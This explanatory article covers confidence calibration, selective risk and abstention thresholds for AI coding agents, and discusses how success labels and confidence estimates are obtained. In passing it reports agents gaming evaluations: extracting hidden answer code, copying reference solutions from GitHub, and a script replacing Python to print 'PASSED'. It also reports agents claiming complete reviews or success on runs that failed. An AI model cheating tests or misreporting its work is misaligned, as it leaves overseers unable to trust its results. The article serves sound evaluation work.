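# Selective risk and calibration of AI agents: measuring confidence against success and setting abstention thresholds

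## Confidence, success and abstention in an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model does a job by picking an action, such as opening a file or running a command, receiving the result and picking the next action, until it stops and returns its work. A coding agent returns a patch, which is a set of changes to a program's code. Suppose a coding agent submits a patch for a bug in a firm's invoicing software and reports a 90% probability that the fix is correct. An engineer must decide whether to merge the patch (make it part of the program) without reading it. Reading it would take her an hour, while dealing with a broken patch after merging it would take her about ten hours.

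She can find out how much to trust the 90%. She can look up how often patches rated 90% have worked, which is a question of calibration. She can also work out how many of the merged patches would be broken, and how much reading would remain, if she merged every patch rated 90% or above and read the others. That is a question of selective risk.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) follows one patch through four assessments, all by agents built on the same model. The agents estimated a 72% chance of success before any work, 78% partway through, 92% for the finished patch, and 85% when told to look for bugs, but the patch failed. Across 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of larger software changes, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for finished patches averaged 73%, while it succeeded on 35% of the tasks. The figures were 77% and 22% for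 Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. These were leading models when the study appeared in February 2026. A hundred tasks is a small sample, but gaps of 34 to 55 percentage points are far too wide to be due to chance.

### Ten invented runs

A *task* is one job given to an agent, such as fixing a reported bug. A *run* is one attempt at a task, from the agent's first step to its final result. The same agent may succeed on some runs of a task and fail on others. Each run has a *success label*, which is 1 if the run did what the task required and 0 if it did not.

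*Confidence* is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that a run succeeds. The agent can state it in its written answer, a separate model can produce it after reviewing the patch, or a formula can compute it from the record of the run. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, compute it from the numerical states inside the model while the agent works. The definitions that follow apply regardless of where the number comes from.

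The table lists ten runs, invented for the sake of the arithmetic, each on a different task.

| Run | Confidence | Success label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0 |

The ten confidences add up to 8.00, so their mean, the *expected success*, is 0.80. Four of the ten runs succeeded, so the *observed success* is 0.40. (Observed success over all runs is also called the *base rate*.) *Overconfidence* is expected minus observed success, when the difference is positive. Here it is 0.40, close to what Kaddour and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2-Codex.

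*Abstention* means not acting, or not accepting the result, and passing the task to someone else, here the engineer. The *threshold* is the lowest confidence at which she accepts a run. At a threshold of 0.90, she accepts runs 1 to 4 and reads the other six. *Coverage* is the share of tasks accepted, here 4/10 = 0.4. *Selective risk* is the failure rate among accepted tasks, here 1/4 = 0.25 because run 3 failed.

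If she had merged everything, six of the ten patches would have been broken. With the threshold, her failure rate fell from 60% to 25%, though she also had to read one good patch, run 6, unnecessarily. The four accepted runs have a mean confidence of 0.945, which implies about one failure in eighteen, far fewer than the one in four she got. With only four accepted runs, a single different label would move the selective risk by 25 points, so ten runs are too few to set a policy on.

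### The reject option

Engineers were working on this kind of decision in the 1950s, for machines that had to read printed characters despite worn type and electrical noise. Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) treated recognition as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a weight to each consequence, including an error and a refusal to answer, and looks for the system with the lowest expected loss. Chow also considered a version without those weights, which minimises the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the optimum rejection rule and the general relation between the two rates.

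Chow's rule is to abstain when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from abstaining. The engineer loses ten hours to a broken merge and spends one hour reading a patch. If a patch works with probability *p*, merging it unread loses her (1 − *p*) × 10 hours on average, which is less than one hour when *p* is above 0.9. Her threshold of 0.90 therefore follows from the rule, provided that the confidences are true probabilities.

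The agent's stated confidences are not the true probabilities of success. Going by those confidences, merging runs 1 to 4 unread should save the reviewer four hours of reading and lose her 0.22 × 10 = 2.2 hours on average, but one patch breaks and she loses ten hours. Chow's analysis assumed that the underlying probabilities were fully known. Fumera and colleagues pointed out in 2000 that the rule is no longer optimal when those probabilities are estimated with error, as El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) note in their survey of earlier work in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*.

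El-Yaniv and Wiener treated coverage and risk as separate quantities, instead of starting from a penalty for rejection, and studied which combinations a learner can achieve. They called this the risk-coverage trade-off, and used "selective classification" to mean classifying with an option to refuse. They defined risk as the average loss on accepted cases, which equals the total loss on accepted cases divided by the number of all cases, then divided by coverage. For the engineer that is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, the same figure as before. A user can then set a maximum error rate, such as 2%, and ask for the largest coverage that meets it.

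El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that even for linear classifiers, and even when a perfect classifier exists, some data distributions force a learner that guarantees zero errors to reject every case. This is a worst case in an idealized mathematical setting and does not transfer directly to coding agents, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent held to a very low risk can still accept a useful share of tasks.

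*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that the same kind of strategy is optimal whether one assigns a fixed loss to rejection, caps the risk or sets a minimum coverage. The strategy is to rank cases by expected loss, accept those below a cut-off and reject those above it, though cases exactly at the cut-off may need a random draw. Only the cut-off differs between the three versions, and all of them need confidences that rank the cases correctly. Chow's version, which assigns a loss to rejection, also needs the confidence values themselves to be accurate, because it sets the cut-off directly from the losses.

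### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the actual success rate. Among all runs given a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should succeed, and among those given 0.3, about 30%. Formally, P(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p* for every value *p* that occurs, where *Y* is the success label and *c* is the confidence. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks successful runs above failed ones. An agent can have either without the other, as two more invented agents illustrate. Each attempts ten tasks and succeeds on four.

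The constant agent assigns a confidence of 0.40 to every run. Its expected and observed success rates are both 0.40, so it is perfectly calibrated. However, its confidence scores don't help in deciding which patches to read, because a threshold of 0.40 or lower accepts all ten runs, six of them broken, and any higher threshold accepts none.

The sorting agent assigns a confidence of 0.9 to each of its four successes and 0.8 to each of its six failures. With a threshold of 0.85, the engineer merges only the four good patches, for a coverage of 0.4 and a selective risk of zero. But the agent's average confidence is 0.84, while its observed success rate is 0.40. An engineer who treated the confidences as probabilities of success and merged every patch rated 0.8 or higher would merge all six broken patches along with the good ones.

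The sorting agent is more useful than the constant agent. A user could learn from a few dozen labelled runs that the sorting agent reports 0.9 when it succeeds and 0.8 when it fails, and then interpret its confidences accordingly. No such correction helps with the constant agent, because its confidence is the same whether it succeeds or fails.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between calibration and discrimination to DeGroot and Fienberg, who in 1983 separated calibration from what they called refinement. The distinction affects how to read results about agents. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language model to attach better confidences to its steps in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores. Only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful runs.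 Training lowered the mean confidence from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, depending on the variant, and the measured calibration error fell steeply. Hathidara attributes much of that fall to the agent learning the base rate, which an agent that reports the same confidence at every step could also match. Evidence that training also improved discrimination has to come from other measures, which Hathidara reports separately.

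An agent's confidence estimates can be both too high and poor at distinguishing tasks it will complete from tasks it will fail. When Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chance of success before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, which was far too high and left almost no room for estimates to differ between tasks.

Good sorting can be enough to choose which runs to accept, but calibration can still matter when the confidence value also affects what to do next. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) gives the example of a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will most likely prove correct, but a doctor who knows about the 30% risk may plan the patient's care quite differently. The engineer is in a similar position whenever she has more choices than merging a patch or reading it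 in full. She might skim a patch at 0.9 and rewrite one at 0.3, so she needs to know how closely those numbers match actual success rates.

### Why agents are harder than question answering

Much of the earlier work on language models concerns single answers. Kadavath and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a model can predict which questions it will answer correctly, and called the quantity "the probability that I know". Kaddour and colleagues extend it to "the probability that I succeed": the chance that an agent completes the task, given whatever information is available when someone asks. Hathidara writes the same target for each step of a run as

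P(*Y* = 1 | *h*ₜ),

where *Y* is the success label of the whole run and *h*ₜ is the history up to step *t*, meaning the instructions, the actions so far and the results that came back. Before the first step the history contains little more than the task description. By the end it contains the finished patch. The right value can therefore change during a run without any earlier value having been a mistake.

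The chance that an agent will complete its task differs from the chance that its current step is right, and either can be high when the other is low. The invoicing agent may open the right file for a bug it will never fix. It may also make a bad edit, run the tests, see them fail and correct the edit two steps later. Often it isn't clear what "the right step" would mean, because two agents can fix the same bug by editing different files in a different order. Hathidara argues that having so many valid routes makes the correctness of a single step ill-defined, which leaves the final outcome as the only usable label.

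Calibrated confidences for the steps of a run do not determine the probability that the run succeeds. Multiplying them is valid only if the steps fail independently of each other. If 20 independent steps each succeed with probability 0.98, and all of them must succeed, the run succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so small risks compound quickly. Lin and colleagues show why independence matters with two steps whose success depends on the same toss of a fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 for each is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 0.25. But the run succeeds with probability 0.5 if both steps succeed on heads, and never succeeds if one needs heads and the other tails. Multiplication also assumes that no later step can repair an earlier failure, and agents often retry failed steps.

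Tools add uncertainty from outside the model. A search may return an outdated page, or a test server may be down. Lin and colleagues point out that inspecting the model itself cannot quantify this uncertainty. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) list it among the reasons why methods made for single answers do not carry over to agents, along with compounding errors and failures with obscure causes.

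Success labels also take longer to collect for agents. A model that answers questions usually gets a label for each answer at once, but an agent gets one label for a run of perhaps dozens of steps, and the runs in Kaddour and colleagues' study could last around 15 minutes each. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on only 22 of a hundred tasks, which is little data for checking a probability. A confidence estimate that arrives only with the finished result comes too late to prevent a wasted or harmful run, so an operator would like one earlier, when there is less history to base it on.

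## Deciding what counts as success and collecting the runs

Every calibration figure compares confidence with success labels, so a wrong label distorts the figure even when the confidence is right. Run 3 of the ten invented runs had a confidence of 0.93 and a label of 0. Suppose its patch fixed the invoicing bug but failed because a test expected the words "invalid date" where the agent had written "date not valid". Correcting the label to 1 raises observed success from 0.40 to 0.50, lowers overconfidence from 0.40 to 0.30, and lowers selective risk at a threshold of 0.90 from 25% to zero. If instead run 3 was a failure, and run 2 passed its tests but corrupts every invoice dated 29 February, correcting run 2's label to 0 raises overconfidence from 0.40 to 0.50 and selective risk from 25% to 50%.

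Real agents show this effect too. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* follows 15 agents on two benchmarks and scores, among other things, how well their confidence predicts their success. Almost all of those scores improved when the researchers kept only tasks free of grading errors.

### Where labels come from

Benchmarks for coding agents mostly use hidden tests, small programs that check how the patched software behaves and that the agent can't see while it works. SWE-bench and its successors take an issue (a bug report or a request) from a public project and grade the agent's patch with the tests that came with the developers' own fix. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, can also review the patch. Outside benchmarks, a firm can check whether developers merged the patch, or whether they later had to undo or repair it.

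| Source of label | Cost | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | High to write and check, then very low per run | Minutes | Good patches fail over details the task never mentioned; bad patches pass because the tests check too little |
| Maintainer review | Skilled time for every patch | Hours to days | Reviewers disagree, and turn down working code for its style |
| Merging | Almost none, since the record already exists | Hours to days, sometimes never | Merges without review; rejections unrelated to the patch |
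| Later reverts and fixes | Moderate, since someone must link each fix to its cause | Weeks to months | Bugs that nobody has noticed count as successes |

Merge records are the easiest of these to collect and the hardest to interpret. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests (proposals to merge a patch) from five coding agents. Developers had merged 71.5% and closed 21.6%. The other 6.9% were still open, so they had no label. The median decision took under an hour for OpenAI Codex and 13 hours for Copilot. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports merge rates in the same data ranging from 43% for Copilot to 83% for Codex.

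Those rates are not success rates. Earlier work summarised in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests, and clear agent failure in only 35.7% of the rejected ones. Some merged patches also succeeded partly because people helped. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that, among 717 pull requests inspected by hand, 15.4% of the merged ones needed explicit involvement from a reviewer.

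*Who Finishes the Job?* also examines the fixes that developers later made to agents' merged patches. A later fix is the closest sign of what the invoicing engineer worries about, a broken patch already in her program. But developers can fix a bug only after somebody notices it, and in live use many labels arrive late or never.

### Tests that fail good patches and pass bad ones

Kaddour and colleagues' measure of overconfidence depends on the hidden tests of SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. A review by investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and a review by five software engineers per task found 249 (34.1%).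 Some tests required implementation details that the task never specified, and others checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Some task descriptions pointed to the wrong behaviour or left out requirements that the tests enforced.

OpenAI has some interest in blaming the tasks, because its own models are graded on this benchmark. However, a team from Reflection AI and Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, changed even more of them. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, after a review on which 23 engineers spent 404 hours. Of the 480, 228 needed repairs only to the grading setup or a fact about the environment, so not all of them are cases of a wrong grade. In 141 tasks, the tests required something the instructions never stated. One of these tasks asked for a scan of installed Mac applications. Agents took the application's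 name from its folder, as instructed, and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". Once the instructions mentioned dropping the ending, all five systems the team compared solved the task. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a separate revision of the benchmark that changed 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. Its count is probably low, because it started from publicly reported problems instead of checking every task.

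Errors in the agent's favour are also common. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human annotators had screened for unfair tests. About 20% of the patches that had passed the original tests failed the new ones, and the top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited each passing patch individually. An agent looks for a requirement in the task that the patch may violate and writes a test for it. The test counts against the patch only if the reference solution passes it, the patch fails it, and a second agent agrees that the task requires that behaviour. For GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Pro, 219 of 751 passing runs (29.2%) failed this audit, which lowers the success rate from 51.4% to 36.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, the share was 7.6%.

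The gap between 20% and 7.6% on the same benchmark arises partly because the patches came from different agents and partly because the methods differ. Yao and colleagues point out that *SWE-ABS* derives the expected behaviour from the reference patch, so its tests can fail a patch for a choice that the task left open. On three other benchmarks, only about half of the runs that failed the *SWE-ABS* tests also failed the *TestJack* audit, which relies on language models to judge what a task requires. There is good evidence that false passes occur, but their exact rate remains uncertain.

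### What maintainers turn down

Tests also leave out much of what a reviewer looks at. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The agents ran on five models, the oldest from 2024 and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all but 31 of the patches had passed the hidden tests. METR mixed in 47 human reference patches that the projects had merged years earlier or otherwise accepted as the official fix. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason.

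The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human reference patches. METR used this figure to adjust for noise in the reviews, dividing every acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% scores 50%. After the adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged. Success rates based on the tests were 24 percentage points higher than those based on the maintainers' decisions with the adjustment, and 35 points higher without it. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the patch after review, and newer models may do better. Valid fixes rarely failed the tests. METR looked at failed patches from 27 tasks and found only one task where a valid fix had been rejected. However, METR did not choose those patches at random, and the annotators of SWE-bench Verified had already screened out many unfair tests,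 so the figure doesn't carry over to SWE-bench Pro.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches ranged from poor style to failure to fix the bug. The difference matters to the invoicing engineer because clumsy code that works may take her a few extra minutes someday, while a broken merge loses her ten hours. To measure how often unread merges will hurt her, she can ask reviewers for their reasons, as METR did, and label a patch 0 only if it fails to fix the bug or breaks something else. To measure how often a patch will need no further work, she should also label style rejections 0. She should choose between these measures before she sees any results.

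Suppose an agent reports 0.9 confidence in every patch and 90% of its patches work, so it is perfectly calibrated. If reviewers reject every broken patch but also mistakenly reject 32% of the working ones, observed success is 0.9 × 0.68, or about 0.61, and the agent looks overconfident by 29 points. Dividing observed success by 0.68 corrects the average but leaves the individual labels as noisy as before. A majority vote among three such reviewers only lowers the share of working patches rejected from 32% to 24%, even if their mistakes are independent.

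### Runs that cheat

An agent may pass the tests without solving the task, so evaluators have to decide how to label such runs. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

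METR estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) when METR counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. METR considers none of these numbers robust.

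For a decision about accepting work, a run that cheated should get a 0, because code that merely satisfies a test doesn't fix the invoicing bug. Discarding these runs would make the agent's work look better than the work the engineer receives, where patches that cheat also come with a confidence. She should also count these runs separately, since any that the detection method misses will be wrongly labeled as successes.

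### How much of the overconfidence could be label error?

Kaddour and colleagues reported their figures for finished patches, from 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, before OpenAI's audit. A crude way to allow for broken tests is to add 30 percentage points to each observed success rate, which assumes that the agent solved every broken task and that the tests wrongly rejected all of those solutions.

| Model | Expected success | Observed success | Overconfidence | Observed success plus 30 | Overconfidence left |
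|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 38 points | 65% | 8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 55 points | 52% | 25 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 34 points | 57% | 4 points |

All three agents remain overconfident, though Claude Opus 4.5 only barely. The calculation assumes that the 100 tasks contain the same share of broken ones as the full 731. This is reasonable because Kaddour and colleagues drew them at random, but by chance the sample could contain anywhere from about 22 to 38 broken tasks. With 38, the gap for GPT-5.2-Codex would disappear and Claude Opus 4.5 would be 4 points underconfident, while Gemini 3 Pro would still be 17 points overconfident.

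The other assumption, that every error went against the agent, is far too generous. An agent will have passed some of the broken tasks and failed others through its own mistakes. OpenAI's 30% also includes tasks whose tests check too little, which mostly help the agent. The investigator agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in that group, and the engineers put 9.4% there. Excluding those tasks reduces the correction to between 23 and 25 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 is still overconfident by at least 9 points.

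False passes, by contrast, make overconfidence look smaller than it is. If 29.2% of these agents' successes were false, as Yao and colleagues found for GPT-5.6 Sol, their success rates would fall to about 25%, 16% and 19%, and overconfidence would grow to 48, 61 and 42 points. Applying that rate to three older models is a guess, but it is no more speculative than the assumption behind the 30 points. It seems very likely that these agents were overconfident, but the amount is quite uncertain.

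An adjusted average doesn't identify which runs are mislabeled, so it can't correct the selective risk at a given threshold. That requires rechecking individual runs, with the same scrutiny for confident successes as for confident failures. Rechecking only the confident failures, because they look suspicious, finds only the errors that went against the agent and so makes it look better than it is.

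### Why the agent's closing report is not a label

An agent usually ends a run by writing a summary of what it did. This summary is the agent's own opinion of its work, and its confidence often is too. Counting "fixed and tested" as a success (1) and comparing it with the agent's confidence therefore tests only whether the two opinions are consistent.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, checked such summaries against the record of each run. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, asks an agent to review a set of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit or a decision on whether to ship a payments service. All the files fit in the model's context at once. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. Even by this lenient standard, agents built on 12 models left at least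 one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's final response was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The rates shouldn't be read as typical, though. There are only five scenarios, and the team designed them to demand thorough reading because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

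Agents' reports are inaccurate less often in ordinary work, but still far too often to serve as success labels. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. A report can misdescribe work that succeeded, so this is not the rate at which tasks failed.

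Agents can report success on tasks they failed. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in email, calendar and payment apps, agents enter "success" or "fail" in a status field when they finish, and a program then checks what actually changed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) counts 1,879 failed runs with a completed status field, and the agent had entered "success" in 1,425 of them (76%). The 1,879 runs came from two agent designs that sometimes reported failure. Two other designs entered "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome.

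### Collecting the runs

The engineer should draw her tasks at random from the work she intends to hand over, in this case past bug reports for the invoicing software. Results from other projects may not transfer. In METR's study, the adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, although both are Python projects in the same benchmark. A public benchmark may also be too easy by now to be of much use for measuring confidence. Claude Opus 5 failed only 4 of the 642 tasks in the repaired SWE-bench Pro, too few to judge whether its confidence drops when it is about to fail.

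She should run the agent several times on each task, as Princeton University recommends. She can't judge from one run whether a confidence of 0.6 was sensible for that task, but six successes in ten runs would support it. Princeton's consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs on a task. The score is 1 when all the runs end the same way and 0 when half of them succeed. A task with three successes in four runs scores 0.25.

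The agent must not be able to look up the answers. While auditing its own setup for GAIA, a benchmark whose questions often require browsing the web and reading attached files, the Princeton team found three ways in which the agent could get at them:

- The input file for each task also contained the correct answer. The agent received only one field of it but could open the folder where the file lay, so the team removed the answer.
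- The paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name, which told the agent what to search for. The team took the name out.
- Copies of the answers were online, and in many cases the agent went straight to one. The team blocked the common sites that host them.

In an earlier round of work by Dan and colleagues, a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and only 237 of those successes remained once GitHub was blocked. They now cut off all network access except to the model itself, remove the project's later history, and apply each patch to a fresh copy of the software before grading. Without the fresh copy, an agent can tamper with the grading. Under the old setup, a script got full marks by replacing the Python program with one that prints "PASSED". An engineer who reuses old bug reports has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the fix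 is already in her project's history. She has to restore the code to its state before the fix and delete the later history.

Next she divides the tasks into a fitting set and a testing set. She uses the fitting set to correct the confidences and choose a threshold, and the testing set only to measure how well the correction and threshold work. All runs of a task must go into the same set. Otherwise she would test the correction partly on tasks she had used to fit it, and it would look better than it is.

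Repeated runs also affect the uncertainty of the results, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task and each task has *m* runs, then *n* runs carry about as much information on the success rate as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent runs. In a comparison of nine combinations of model and agent software, Dan and colleagues found that the task accounted for 32% of the variance in success, which suggests a *ρ* of around 0.32. Five runs on each of 100 tasks would then be worth about 219 independent runs instead of 500. However often she repeats them, 100 tasks can never be worth more than about 313. Once she has a few runs per task, new tasks tell her more about the success rate than further repeats.

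The simplest way to get accurate confidence intervals is to resample whole tasks. An evaluator with 500 runs across 100 tasks draws 100 tasks at random, allowing repeats, takes all the runs of each task drawn, and recalculates a figure such as overconfidence or selective risk. She repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results is her interval. Resampling single runs would treat all 500 as independent and, in this example, make the interval for observed success about a third too narrow. METR resampled single patches in the maintainer study even though several models had attempted the same tasks, so its published intervals may also be somewhat too narrow.

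## Getting a confidence estimate from an agent

Once the engineer has labelled runs, she needs a confidence estimate for each one. She can ask the agent to state one, compute one from the probabilities of the words it wrote, combine scores from its separate steps, run it several times and compare the results, or have a second agent review the patch.

| Source of confidence | Access needed | Extra cost per run | Typical failure |
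|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | The agent's text | One question | Too high, with little spread |
| Token probabilities | The model's probability for each word or word piece | Almost none | Reflects certainty about wording, and may rank runs backwards |
| Scores combined over steps | A score for every step | Depends on the score | Errors in the step scores carry over |
| Agreement between runs | Several complete runs of the task | Several times the original run | The runs share a mistake |
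| Review by a second agent | The task, the code and the patch | One more agent run | Plausible code gets a high estimate |

### Asking for a percentage

The simplest procedure is to add a question to the task ("How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that your patch is correct?"), find the number in the reply and divide it by 100. This works with any agent that returns text. Hathidara has the agent attach a number to every action, and records 0.5 when the number is missing or garbled. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of code generation, leaves a missing number blank, and uses the last one if the model gives several. A blank is safer for the engineer, because a filled-in 0.5 would count in her calibration figures as if the agent had reported it. She can read the patches that have no number herself.

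In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) ask the model whether the run succeeded, yes or no, and how likely its answer is to be right. If the model gives probability *q*, the confidence that the run succeeded is *q* after a yes and 1 − *q* after a no, so "no, 0.9" means a confidence of 0.1. They also test a version in which the model answers only "True" or "False", and the confidence is the probability it assigned to "True". This requires access to the model's token probabilities.

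The confidence percentages that agents state are usually too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three ways of prompting for them and finds that confidence exceeds observed success in all three, although the percentages still help somewhat with ranking. The paper suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues found that web search makes agents severely overconfident because the retrieved information is noisy, whereas tools that verify a result can reduce overconfidence.

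### Token probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each. If the tokens of one step have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_L, the probability of the whole step is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_L.

The product of a step's token probabilities is low for long steps even when every token was nearly certain. Fifty tokens at 0.98 each give 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. Taking the *L*-th root, where *L* is the number of tokens, removes the effect of length and returns 0.98. A related measure is entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, summed over the possible next tokens and averaged over the step. It is low when the model strongly favours one token at each point.

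A run has many steps, so the engineer must also choose whether to use the mean, lowest, first or last step score as the confidence for the whole run. Bouchard and Chauhan tested these choices with five models on four sets of tool-use tasks, three of them in customer service. They measured discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a random successful run has higher confidence than a random failed one, where 0.5 is chance. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, the mean of the step probabilities had an AUROC of 0.73, while the first step's probability alone had 0.23. Of 240 combinations of model, task set and formula, 91 scored below chance, and 21 of those had confidence intervals entirely below 0.5.

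These failures make sense because a token probability measures how predictable the agent's next words are. The invoicing agent may assign very high probability to the tokens in a line of code that has nothing to do with the bug. The method's main advantage is that it needs no extra model calls if the supplier provides the probabilities.

*How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) uses a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to estimate whether a coding agent's actions will succeed. The smaller model reads each action and computes the probability of its tokens, which a formula fitted on past runs converts into a probability of success. The action goes ahead if this probability is above a threshold. Otherwise, the agent gets a hint and tries again, and it abstains after a set number of retries. "Success" here means that the code runs without raising an error, so a useless patch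 can count as a success. Mammen and colleagues instead average the agent model's internal states over a run's actions and fit a predictor to the result. This requires the model's weights, and they tested it on small open models.

### Combining scores along a run

The two simplest rules, both of which *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) mentions, are to multiply the step confidences or to take the lowest. Multiplication assumes independent steps. Lin and colleagues give the correction for two steps with success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and correlation *ρ*:

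P(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two steps each have a 0.9 probability of success and their successes have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.855, instead of the 0.81 given by plain multiplication. For longer runs in which every step must succeed, the exact rule is to multiply the probability of each step *given that all earlier steps succeeded*. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, Lin and colleagues found that successes were positively correlated for both models they tested, and that plain multiplication gave too low a figure after a few steps. Positive correlation therefore can't explain why an agent's multiplied confidences are far too high, and the step confidences themselves are suspect.

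Other methods carry uncertainty forward from one step to the next. *UProp* (2025) splits the uncertainty at each step into a part due to the current situation and a part inherited from earlier decisions. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, suggests the update

*cₜ* = *δrₜ* + (1 − *δ*)*cₜ*₋₁*γ*,

where *rₜ* is the raw confidence of the current step, *cₜ*₋₁ is the running confidence from the step before, and *δ* sets the weight of the new step. The discount *γ* is the probability that the agent had assigned to the kind of tool result it then received. Suppose *δ* is 0.4 and both confidences are 0.9. If the agent gave an 80% chance to its tests passing and they pass, the new confidence is 0.36 + 0.432 = 0.79. If it gave a 10% chance to their failing and they fail, the new confidence is 0.36 + 0.054 = 0.41. Even the expected result lowers the number, so nobody should read it as a probability of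 success before correcting it on labelled runs. The formula is still a proposal. Mao's reported test of its predecessor was on reasoning problems.

*SAUP* (2024) weights each step's uncertainty by the agent's situation. Learning the weights requires hand-labelled data, and any error in the step estimates carries into the total. Bouchard and Chauhan tried simplified versions inspired by it on their customer-service tasks, and the best of these averaged an AUROC of 0.43, below chance. In *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, Almeida, Dasari and colleagues tested another simplified version, which has the agent redo steps with high uncertainty. Success on the first submitted patch rose by up to 15.6 percentage points across three models, and runs took 1.2 to 3 times as long. A second try might help at any step, so the gain alone doesn't establish that the uncertainty scores identified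 the right steps to redo.

### Agreement between runs

Agreement is the share of extra runs that reach the same outcome as the original. If the engineer has the agent fix the invoicing bug four more times, and three of those patches behave like the first, the confidence is 3/4 = 0.75. Deciding whether two patches behave alike usually takes another model or a set of tests. A formula that takes less computation compares the kinds of action used in two runs, dividing the number they share by the number that appear in either. A run that searched, edited and tested has an agreement of 2/3 with one that only searched and edited. Coding agents use much the same few actions on every task, so this formula is probably of little use to the engineer.

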